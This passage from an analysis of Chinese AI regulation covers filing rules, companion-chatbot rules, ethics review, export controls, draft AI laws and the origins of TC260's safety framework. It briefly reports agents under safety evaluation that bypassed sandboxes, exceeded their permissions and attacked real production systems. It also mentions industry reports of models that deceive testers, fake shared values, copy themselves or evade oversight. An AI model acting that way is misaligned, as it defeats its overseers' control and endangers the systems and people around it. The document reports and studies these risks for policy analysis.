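| Measures on AI ethics review | Issued in April 2026 | Universities, research institutes and companies | Evaluation, of projects |
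| Rules on AI companions | In force since July 2026 | Providers of companion services | Monitoring, of users in distress |
| Registration of technology exports | In force since October 2026 | Exporters | Open-weight models, without a safety test |

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature passed the first revision of the 2017 Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. According to Concordia AI's summary of the new Article 20, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It will also improve ethical guidelines, strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight, and promote the use of AI in managing cybersecurity.

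Article 20 assigns tasks only to the state and places no duties on companies. It is in the law's second chapter, on support for and promotion of cybersecurity, which describes in general terms what the government will do. Other chapters do place duties on companies. For example, network operators must keep their logs for at least six months, and authorities can fine those that do not. Article 20 also names no particular danger, not even cyberattacks carried out with AI, an obvious subject for this law.

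CAC could cite Article 20 in a future rule on testing frontier models, since the article mentions monitoring and evaluation. Chinese ministries usually cite a higher law as the basis for their rules, as CAC and its partners did with the Cybersecurity Law when they issued the generative AI measures in 2023. Concordia AI sees the revision as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

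### Filing a generative AI service

The 2023 interim measures require any provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise society to carry out a security assessment and file with CAC. This is the duty that most affects Chinese AI companies, and in practice it covers most chatbots open to the public.

A provider first assesses its own service, normally against GB/T 45654, the national standard that lists the 31 content and service risks. It sends the results to CAC's provincial office with supporting material, which includes the keyword library and test questions, according to Concordia AI. Officials study the documents and can test the model with their own questions. The provincial office then passes the case to CAC in Beijing for a final review. A company that only builds an app on a model already on file can usually complete a simpler local registration instead.

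The filing procedure works much like a licence, because a provider that launches without a filing number risks an order to suspend its service. The Chinese term, *bei'an* (备案), suggests only that a company notifies the authorities. In practice, the procedure makes GB/T 45654 compulsory, although it is a recommended standard. A provider could legally assess its service another way, but it would then have to persuade an official who refers to the standard.

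This assessment does not cover frontier risks separately, because the standard has no tests for them and the measures do not require any. An official could still ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and object to the answer.

The duties after launch are slightly broader. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (for instance through further training) and report to the authorities. If it discovers a user engaged in illegal activity, it must warn the user or restrict the service, keep records and report the case. This rule would presumably apply when someone asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon. However, the duty begins only when the provider discovers the activity, and it concerns the user's conduct, not the model's abilities.

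The measures also leave out much of what worries the scientists. They do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so the hypothetical laboratory model that 200 researchers use to find software flaws would need no filing. According to Concordia AI's summary of an article in *Science*, Chinese legal and industry experts explain that Chinese regulation focuses on service providers and exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. A developer that publishes weights without running a service can therefore avoid the filing.

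Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of two expert proposals for an AI law, co-wrote that article, as did employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The article defends the exemptions as good for innovation, but it also recognises "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models. It recommends more caution with frontier models and calls for Chinese developers to give better evidence of their safety measures. The participation of Alibaba and DeepSeek employees is notable because both companies are leading developers of open models. However, the article does not propose a test that a model must pass before release.

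### AI companions and ethics review

CAC can write detailed duties quickly. It published draft rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July, about seven months after the draft.

The final rules apply to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", such as AI companions. According to Concordia AI's account of the main changes from the draft, providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other intimate relationships. They must have separate modes for different age groups and get parental consent for children under 14. The rules also forbid content made for minors that could lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour or cause them extreme emotions.

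The final rules protect adults less than the draft would have. The draft would have required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user had thoughts of suicide. The final Article 13 instead requires providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI explains that the final version dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The agencies also narrowed the scope to exempt tutoring bots and productivity assistants.

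CAC gave up human takeover, a simple form of human control, even for a danger that is easy to understand and may already have victims. Companies would probably object even more strongly to a rule that a person must approve an agent's important actions, since agents are meant to save that person's time. A duty is easier to write when, as with companion services, the product is already on the market, the provider is known, and an inspector can check compliance, for example by testing whether a child can open an account with a virtual girlfriend. Rules on agents could meet these conditions, but a rule against a future irreversible loss of control could not.

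On 2 April 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other institutions issued rules on AI ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees, which review AI projects before they proceed. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text drops those words. Some high-risk projects need a further review by experts.

Unlike the filing with CAC, this duty could cover the laboratory model before anyone outside the company uses it. China's general rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, already require expert review of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. This is fairly close to the scientists' concern about autonomy, although the rule again applies only to certain settings.

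An ethics review is a weak substitute for a capability evaluation. The committee belongs to the institution whose project it reviews, or the institution pays an outside centre to do the work, although the rules forbid one centre from carrying out both reviews of the same project. A committee that meets before training begins also has no model to test. It could make approval conditional on later tests, but the measures, as Concordia AI describes them, contain no such condition. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan supporting standards on topics including risk assessment and reviewers' skills. If the drafters include tests for deception or help with weapons in these standards, such tests could become part of a legal procedure.

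### CAC's warning of September 2026

On 1 September 2026, two weeks before the release of Framework 3.0, a CAC official went further in public than any of these rules. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the cybersecurity coordination bureau, spoke at a press conference for the national cybersecurity week. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang listed five kinds of risk:

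- technical weaknesses that make AI unreliable and hard to explain
- a leap in models' capabilities, with signs of "extreme loss-of-control risk"
- new dangers from agents, especially those with broad permissions on a user's computer
- misuse, with effects on public opinion, scientific research and jobs
- "technological hegemony", meaning export controls and other pressure from certain countries

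On loss of control, Wang cited recent incidents at several technology giants in which agents undergoing safety evaluations had bypassed sandboxes, exceeded their permissions and attacked real production systems outside the test. Wang called for great vigilance. These examples resemble the break-out that TC260 described in Framework 3.0 two weeks later, and the word "extreme" distinguishes them from the everyday faults that Chinese texts also call *shikong*.

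Wang's remark on biology is further from the scientists' concern. Wang said that AI lowers the barriers to entry in biology, genetics and other fields with high ethical risks, and that this could lead to breaches of the basic limits of research ethics. Uplift studies measure how much AI lowers such barriers for non-experts. But Wang did not mention weapons or terrorists, and the remark would apply at least as well to an amateur editing genes at home as to someone planning an attack.

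Concordia AI headlined its 10 September brief "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", very probably referring to this press conference. The warning is a good indication of what CAC considers serious, because Wang was speaking for the regulator and Wang's bureau works on cybersecurity. However, an official's remarks at a press conference have no legal force and create no duty for companies, and CCTV's account mentions no new rule accompanying them.

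When a journalist asked on 15 September how China assesses the risk that AI could help make biological weapons, the foreign ministry cited no binding rule. According to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun said measures against loss of control had to improve in good time, mentioned China's work on laws and ethical rules in general, and cited Framework 3.0, released the day before. If China had a law requiring developers to test whether their models could help make biological weapons, this would have been a natural occasion to mention it.

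CAC's joint guidelines on AI agents, issued in May 2026, are more specific. The Straits Times reports that they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents and to recover from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The newspaper uses the word "require", but under the Administrative Penalty Law, guidelines cannot create penalties. The mandatory standard on agent applications, due around the end of 2027, could make some of these measures enforceable.

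### The AI law that has not arrived

China has no national law devoted to AI. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans included preparing a draft AI law for the legislature. The 2025 plan mentioned only "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, argued that this was a change of method, not a retreat. In essays that Concordia AI summarises, Zhang expected lawmakers to add AI to existing laws, for example by covering assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law, and to write small, targeted rules first. A comprehensive law could follow later.

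This is largely what happened, as the Cybersecurity Law and the companion rules show. In April 2026, two articles in state media still argued against a comprehensive law. One called the conditions "not ripe", and the concern was that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

Official statements became more urgent that summer. On 31 July, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on the AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for faster progress on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen mainly cited political rumours, espionage, data leaks and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so a law written to address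 these threats might not cover loss of control over AI.

On 3 November, the NDRC repeated its promise to legislate on AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) describes the planned legislation as "foundational" and "comprehensive". AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reports, says it would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. Officials also plan safety standards for AI from development to deployment. Rules on development could apply to models that no customer has used yet, which the 2023 measures do not cover. The digest gives no date for the law or the standards.

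Three days later, the legislature ended a session without passing an AI law. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), lawmakers passed laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, revised the Water Law and amended 15 other laws. Their only decision on AI was to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China joined before it had a general AI law of its own.

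Local legislatures may act before the national one. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, presents local AI legislation as a trial run for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. A city can test a reporting requirement or a licence on a small scale, but it is badly placed to regulate frontier models, because a developer can move its registered office to another city and its model can spread across the country within hours.

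### What the expert drafts contain

Legal scholars who advise on policy have drafted their own versions of the missing law. These drafts have no official status, but lawmakers could adopt passages from them.

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the drafts, has made the most direct proposal on catastrophic risk. In a 2025 essay described in AI Safety in China, Zhou cites scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. Zhou proposes a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology. Zhou wants strict criteria to prevent officials from abusing this power, and sees it as a further step after a comprehensive law.

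The safety valve would give the government a power that none of the current rules clearly provides. CAC can suspend a public service that breaks the rules, but the safety valve would also apply to development inside a laboratory. Its value would depend on the criteria for using it. If they required proof that a catastrophe was close, the State Council would probably act too late. A capability threshold would be more practical, because a test can detect a capability before it causes harm. However, the State Council might not learn of the result unless developers were required to test and report.

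A group at Nanjing University published a shorter draft on 9 April 2026. It is 13 pages long by Concordia AI's count, compared with about 30 for each of the two earlier drafts. The lead author, Chen Kun, favours a brief basic law with separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The draft prohibits the use of AI for terrorism and for harming national security. It also classes an activity as high-risk if it has certain capabilities that could cause systemic risk, including automated decision-making, "social mobilization" and spreading across borders.

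That last provision looks like a capability threshold, but it covers different capabilities from the scientists' version. It omits hacking, help with weapons and deceiving testers, and includes social mobilisation, a familiar concern of Chinese internet regulation. The ban on terrorist use is also limited, because it applies to the person who misuses a model. Terrorists already break the law, so requiring developers to find out what their models can do would add more protection.

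In a May 2025 essay summarised by Concordia AI, the experts Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin proposed exempting non-profit open-source developers from some obligations, possibly including registration. In return, these developers would have to publish risk assessments, disclose their data sources, build in safeguards and repair flaws. This exchange is reasonable for ordinary software, but developers of open-weight models would receive the exemption even though they cannot repair every copy of a model they have published.

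Caixin also mentions a Zhejiang University version. The number of drafts shows that Chinese lawyers are very interested in the subject, but Zhou acknowledges that they disagree on whether China needs a comprehensive law now.

### Export controls and the release of models

The newest binding duty on model developers comes from trade law. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists 23 of them as AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. A temporary duty to register exports of these technologies took effect immediately and lasts until the revised list comes into force.

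A company must register before it sells such a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The main details it must enter are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value. The announcement does not mention a safety evaluation, so an official reading the form would not learn whether a model can write attack code or deceive its testers.

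In answers republished by 金融界 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent technology from getting out of control (again *shikong*) and from spreading improperly. The ministries' explanation sounds more like the scientists' concerns than the form does, but *shikong* here means China losing control of where a technology goes, not people losing control of what an AI system does.

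The 14 technologies that the ministries want to ban from export outright include one dangerous capability, the generation of malicious code with AI. Of these binding or proposed rules, this comes closest to a red line on what an AI system can do. But the ban would only stop the technology from leaving the country. Chinese companies could still develop it, and the announcement does not require companies to check whether their general-purpose models have the same ability.

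The controls also exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), drawing on an account close to state television, explains that they do not cover access to a model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A foreign criminal could therefore use a Chinese model over the internet without any export taking place. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to protect Chinese technology from competitors. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal this way, as a limit on transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and its competition with Washington.

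Even so, the registration may be useful for safety. ChinaTechNews reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. If developers have to register before they publish weights, a Chinese authority will know about open releases in advance for the first time. The ministries could ask for capability evaluation results at registration, much as CAC asks for test questions in its own filing. They would need evaluators who can judge the results, since the commerce ministry's usual work is trade.

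### The framework as a yardstick

Regulators can use the framework even if a rule does not mention it. In an interview that 杭州网 republished, Wen Yuheng therefore followed the description of Framework 3.0 as a yardstick by advising companies to meet it themselves first.

The argument is plausible because binding Chinese rules often state duties in general terms. In the case of the agent that copied two million customer records, for instance, data law requires the company to take the measures necessary to protect its data but does not list those measures for AI agents. An investigator could note that TC260 recommends limiting an agent's permissions in Framework 3.0 and conclude that a company that left an administrator's password within the agent's reach had not taken the necessary measures. The company would be penalized under the law, with the framework used as the standard of care.

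There is no known published case of a Chinese regulator using any edition of the framework to punish a company or refuse it an approval. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since authorities rarely publish their reasons for refusing a filing and often settle problems with companies in private. But Wen also described what regulators can do without giving an example of one that had done it. The framework's influence is easier to trace through the standards that TC260 derives from it, and Sheehan and Singer described version 2.0 as a "standards roadmap".

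Unlike GB/T 45654, the framework is not part of any approval process. To apply it, a regulator needs a general duty in some other rule, such as the duty to protect data, and usually an incident that raises the question of whether the company met that duty. Such duties cover leaks, illegal content and network security, but not a model that hides its abilities from testers in a laboratory and has harmed no one. In that case, the company would have no legal duty that the regulator could use the framework to assess.

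## Whether the concepts came from the international documents

The scientists and TC260 could have come to share concepts in three ways. TC260's drafters may have taken them from the consensus documents. Both groups may have drawn on the same research, company reports and American government texts. Or the Chinese wording may have come from earlier Chinese policy.

Much of the framework's language about human control comes from Chinese policy and is older than the consensus documents. The weapons passage in Framework 1.0 closely follows an American executive order. The consensus documents, and the Chinese scientists who worked on them, probably did more to raise the priority of these dangers than to supply the wording.

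### The people behind both sets of documents

Anyone who worked on both a consensus document and the framework could have carried ideas from one to the other. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements of Framework 2.0 include China's most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Chinese contributors to the consensus documents come from the same kinds of institutions. For example, the participants listed by SCAI (2025), the conference behind the first Singapore Consensus, include Chaochao Lu, who leads safe AI work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Jingyu Wang, an assistant researcher at Tsinghua.

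This overlap is weak evidence, because colleagues at a large university may never have discussed the subject. An acknowledgement also doesn't show whether an institution wrote a section or only commented on a draft. Alibaba and Huawei could even have brought ideas from 2.0 into the second Singapore Consensus, since their staff contributed to it and it came out ten months after 2.0.

Links through particular people and one small organisation are more informative.

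| Person or organisation | Part in the consensus documents | Link to Chinese policy | Early enough for 2.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Venice dialogue, both Singapore editions | Adviser to the State Council | Yes |
| Andrew Yao | Co-founder of IDAIS | Leading member of China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes | Yes |
| Zhou Bowen | Second Singapore edition | Head of TC260's working group on AI security | No, only for 3.0 |
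| Concordia AI | *International AI Safety Report*, second Singapore edition | Member of the same working group | No, only for 3.0 |

Xue and Yao were active early enough to influence 2.0, but no public evidence shows that either helped draft it. Zhou has the most direct link. Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's spring 2026 podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Zhou leads the new group, evidently WG9, and that Zhou's laboratory is one of the Chinese organisations most concerned with safety. However, WG9 writes standards, and its members may not have written Framework 3.0.

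### How far experts influence policy

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) make the most detailed case for influence in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They draw on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023, senior Chinese AI figures took part in the Bletchley summit and joined an international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. According to Singer and colleagues, this made safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy, though a less important one than economic growth.

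In February 2025, well-connected experts including Xue, Yao and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying used this opening to found the China AI Safety and Development Association. Chinese academics often bring policy ideas to senior officials, so an official could have heard about the IDAIS red lines from Yao without reading them.

But Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a voice in international discussions. As of June 2025, they had not seen this engagement lead to substantive safety policy in China. Their evidence is therefore stronger on the experts' access to officials than on what that access achieved.

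Geopolitechs is more sceptical, writing in September 2025 that academics still debated AI governance intensely but that much of the debate seemed to have little influence on policy. However, experts helped to write the framework, which Sheehan and Singer describe as a joint effort by many of China's leading specialists.

Both views can be right, because experts may have more influence on advice than on binding rules. For example, TC260's 2024 warning about AI that deceives people or copies itself does not appear in the national standard, although academics also helped write the standard.

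Sheehan asked some of the people involved in 2.0 what its safety passages reflected. Sheehan summarised their answer on ChinaTalk as saying that the issues were on the agenda and people were thinking about them, but did not yet know what they thought. This is the closest thing to a public account from a drafter. It suggests that the drafters had recently taken up ideas from elsewhere, since they would probably have had a more settled position on a long-standing domestic concern, but it does not show where the ideas came from.

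### Hong Yanqing's "consensus concepts"

One Chinese expert, Hong Yanqing, has explicitly linked the framework to an international consensus, telling Jiang that with Framework 2.0 China was "responding to consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good". This appears to support the view that the drafters followed the consensus documents.

But neither concept is among the four that recur in those documents, and both are older. A European Union expert group published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the UN agency ITU has held "AI for Good" summits since 2017. Hong's main example of alignment with international practice is the labelling and tracing of AI-generated content, which Hong compares with American and European regulation. Hong therefore seems to have meant a consensus among governments and international organisations.

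Hong was also explaining the framework after its release, and Jiang does not identify Hong as a drafter. The statement is good evidence that Chinese experts want the framework to look compatible with international norms, but weak evidence of what the drafters read.

### Wording that China had first

Some of the framework's most important language is older than any of the consensus documents. In September 2021, a national expert committee published ethical norms for AI, which give people the right to stop an AI system at any time and require that AI always remain under human control. TC260 uses the same Chinese phrase for the second requirement, *shizhong chuyu renlei kongzhi zhi xia* (始终处于人类控制之下), in Framework 3.0. The committee's chair, Xue Lan, later worked on the Singapore Consensus, so this idea could have travelled from China to the international documents.

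The main steps after that were as follows.

| Date | Event | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Controllability, human control, testing by level of risk |
| October and November 2023 | First IDAIS meeting and Bletchley summit | Audits, shutdown procedures, catastrophic harm |
| February 2024 | TC260 requirements for generative AI | AI that deceives people, copies itself or modifies itself |
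| March 2024 | IDAIS meeting in Beijing | Red lines, including self-replication and seeking power |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Self-replication, seeking power, weapons |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping at a Politburo session on AI | Technical monitoring, risk warning, emergency response |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Principle on preventing loss of control |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Measures to forestall loss of control |
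| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Deception of testers, catastrophic risks |

The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. TC260 therefore had a Chinese source for the concepts of human control and testing AI according to risk.

Emergency response also had Chinese origins that came before Framework 2.0 and did not require an international scientific report. AI Safety in China reports that in 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of CAC, promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. The dangers he mentioned were leaks of personal information, false information and intellectual property violations. By early 2025, according to Concordia AI, China was emphasising AI safety in its planning for national security and emergencies.

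The dates also rule out the Beijing red lines as the source of TC260's concern about AI that copies itself, because TC260 had already mentioned that danger ten days before the Beijing meeting. The idea could still have come from scientists, since a first version of the *Science* article by Bengio, Yao, Xue and others had been public since October 2023.

TC260's use of "catastrophic risk" is more likely to reflect international influence. The term was central to the consensus documents from 2023 on, and TC260 adopted it as a subject for international guidelines only in 2026.

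China's usual way of regulating new technology could explain, without any foreign influence, why officials began to look beyond content in the mid-2020s. On ChinaTalk, Sheehan describes a pattern of "control, harness, govern". The authorities first control what a technology lets people say, then use it to develop the economy, and finally deal with its wider effects. They did this with the internet, and Sheehan thinks AI has just reached the last stage. The pattern would not explain why officials became interested in something as specific as self-replication.

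In 2021, "human control" mainly meant a person's right to refuse or end an AI service. By 2025, TC260 was using the phrase to discuss threats to humanity's survival. The phrase came from Chinese policy, but its new meaning may have come partly from the international scientists.

### Fifty characters from Xi's speech

Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 is almost certainly the immediate source of the second of the two sentences in principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0, the principle on preventing loss of control. In that sentence, TC260 lists means, from laws to emergency response, and gives the aim of keeping AI under human control. A Xinhua commentary of 19 July 2026 quotes Xi in two passages that together match all 50 Chinese characters of the sentence.

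TC260 published them less than two months after the speech. Elsewhere, the framework repeats another of Xi's points, about strengthening awareness of risk and keeping AI safe and controllable. CAC's announcement describes this point as a guiding principle of Framework 2.0.

Chinese government bodies often repeat a leader's wording to show that they are following official policy, so the match is weak evidence of what the drafters had read, and it doesn't show where Xi's advisers found the ideas. Xi had already called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response at the April 2025 Politburo session, and Concordia AI sees TC260's emergency guideline as part of carrying that out. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo that month, warned publicly about loss of control three months later. Scientific advice could therefore have shaped the political wording even if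 no consensus document was involved.

The passages that Xinhua quotes contain no counterpart to the principle's first sentence, which is about the behaviour of AI agents, and do not mention models that deceive their testers.

In Framework 3.0, the principle on loss of control moved away from the scientists' language, while the chapter on risks moved closer to it. This could be because the drafters took the principle from the leadership and the risks from recent reports about AI models.

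### American texts and company reports

The closest match for the weapons passage in Framework 1.0 is an American text, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order defined a class of models that could threaten national security, including models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons and models that automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets. TC260 listed the same two dangers in the same order in 1.0, with the same four verbs and the same reference to non-experts, but it left out radiological weapons and added missiles.

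This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The American definition also covered models that evade human control through deception, but TC260 left that part out. The loss-of-control scenarios in 1.0 and 2.0 don't include deception either. TC260 had mentioned deception in February 2024, so the drafters evidently knew of the idea and probably chose to omit it.

Biden's executive order may also have inspired 1.0's proposal to register AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

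NIST is a less certain source. The similarity that Sheehan and Singer see between its AI Risk Management Framework and TC260's framework is in form. The content of NIST's July 2024 supplement on generative AI is closer to TC260's. The supplement's list of risks begins with "CBRN information or capabilities", and Framework 2.0 warns of losing control over "knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons. But these are ordinary words, and NIST and TC260 could have chosen them independently.

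Chinese scepticism about the danger also suggests that the weapons passage had a foreign origin. Sheehan says on ChinaTalk that people in China have been more sceptical than Americans about the use of AI for CBRN weapons, and tentatively attributes this to China feeling less threatened by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the US National Security Council, disagrees, arguing that the party constantly plans for the worst and that it doubted how much AI adds to existing capabilities. Under either explanation, strong domestic concern is unlikely to have prompted the passage.

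Company reports are a plausible source for the scenario in which AI seizes control. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 discussed models that seek power and described tests of whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. TC260's scenario includes these three behaviours and one other, self-awareness. Later reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Singer and colleagues summarise, describe models that deceive people, pretend to share human values or get around oversight. TC260's drafters could have read such reports directly, and in 3.0 they attribute their examples of misbehaving models to "industry reports".

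A single event can also lead two groups to write about the same danger. At the April 2026 IDAIS meeting in London, participants warned that non-state actors with limited technical ability might gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Five months later, TC260 warned in Framework 3.0 that AI was making complex cyberattacks much easier. But Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model that April because of the model's hacking abilities, and Sheehan calls Mythos the biggest change in the discussion since Framework 2.0. Both groups therefore had reason to write about cyberattacks, even if neither had read the other's work.

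More than one explanation can also apply to the same document. CAICT opens its December 2024 report on AI risk governance with Xi's 2023 initiative, then says it drew widely on international action, other economies' efforts and industry practice. An institute that works this way can present a foreign idea under a Chinese heading, so a Chinese phrase in the framework does not prove that the idea is Chinese.

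In Framework 2.0, TC260 did not use capability thresholds to decide when a developer may release a model, although several foreign examples were available. Such thresholds are common in both the scientists' proposals and company safety frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, has used them since 2024. If a model has reached one of its critical levels, the company reviews the case for the model's safety before external release. In September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0 came out, it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

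### Foreign and domestic readers

If TC260 wrote mainly for foreigners, it had a reason to use their vocabulary without planning to act on it. There is some evidence that foreigners were the main audience. TC260's introduction to Framework 1.0 mentions promoting consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and civil society. Framework 2.0 calls for international rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, and a CNCERT/CC official said at its release that the framework would help multilateral cooperation. In Framework 3.0, even the principle on loss of control includes building an international consensus on governance.

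Sheehan and Singer judge the series to be mainly domestic, with only a secondary role abroad. They think China can lead by example and offer other countries a detailed Chinese approach, but they do not think the framework prepares the ground for any particular agreement. The practical sections support their view, since advice on rolling back a model or checking third-party tools is much more useful to a Chinese company than to a foreign diplomat. In an interview republished by 华侨网, a state television presenter also treated 3.0 as a document for companies, asking how they could turn it into compliance work.

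The lack of citations is another argument against a mainly diplomatic purpose. If TC260 had wanted to impress foreign scientists, it could easily have cited the *International AI Safety Report*, to which China had nominated an adviser. But it may have left out foreign citations to avoid appearing to follow others, especially in a series that China presents as its own contribution to global governance.

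Parts of the framework probably address different readers, so a concept is better evidence of serious intent if a practical measure accompanies it. Developers can act on the measure to filter weapons knowledge out of training data, but not on the commitment to study guidelines on catastrophic risks, whose natural audience is foreign governments. Loss of control appears both in the principle, which has an international aim, and elsewhere with practical measures such as circuit breakers.

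### Evidence that would decide

A citation would be the simplest proof of influence. In May 2026, AI Safety in China described Chinese policy writers who cited the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue. A similar citation in a TC260 background paper would show that its drafters had at least read the report. The published framework contains no such citation, but this proves little because TC260 doesn't identify the sources of its other evidence either.

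Dated drafts would be more useful because they could show when a concept entered the text. If a draft from December 2024 already contained the principle on loss of control, neither the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* nor the first Singapore Consensus could be its source.

If the concepts first appeared in August 2025, that would suggest they came from the meetings in Shanghai the month before. The revised company commitments, released there on 26 July, added frontier risks, according to the security news site Secrss. Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who has long warned about AI, attended the session. It took place seven weeks before the release of 2.0, so there may still have been time to change the text.

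Researchers could also compare the framework's Chinese wording with Chinese translations of the consensus documents. Common terms such as "human control" cannot identify a source, but an unusual phrase might, as the four verbs in the weapons passage do. A shared translation error would be particularly strong evidence of borrowing.

Finally, the drafters could explain who proposed each passage and what that person had been reading. However, a drafter might emphasise international cooperation to a foreign interviewer and Xi's instructions to a Chinese one. Notes from the drafting meetings would be more reliable, because participants would have written them before anyone asked where the ideas came from.
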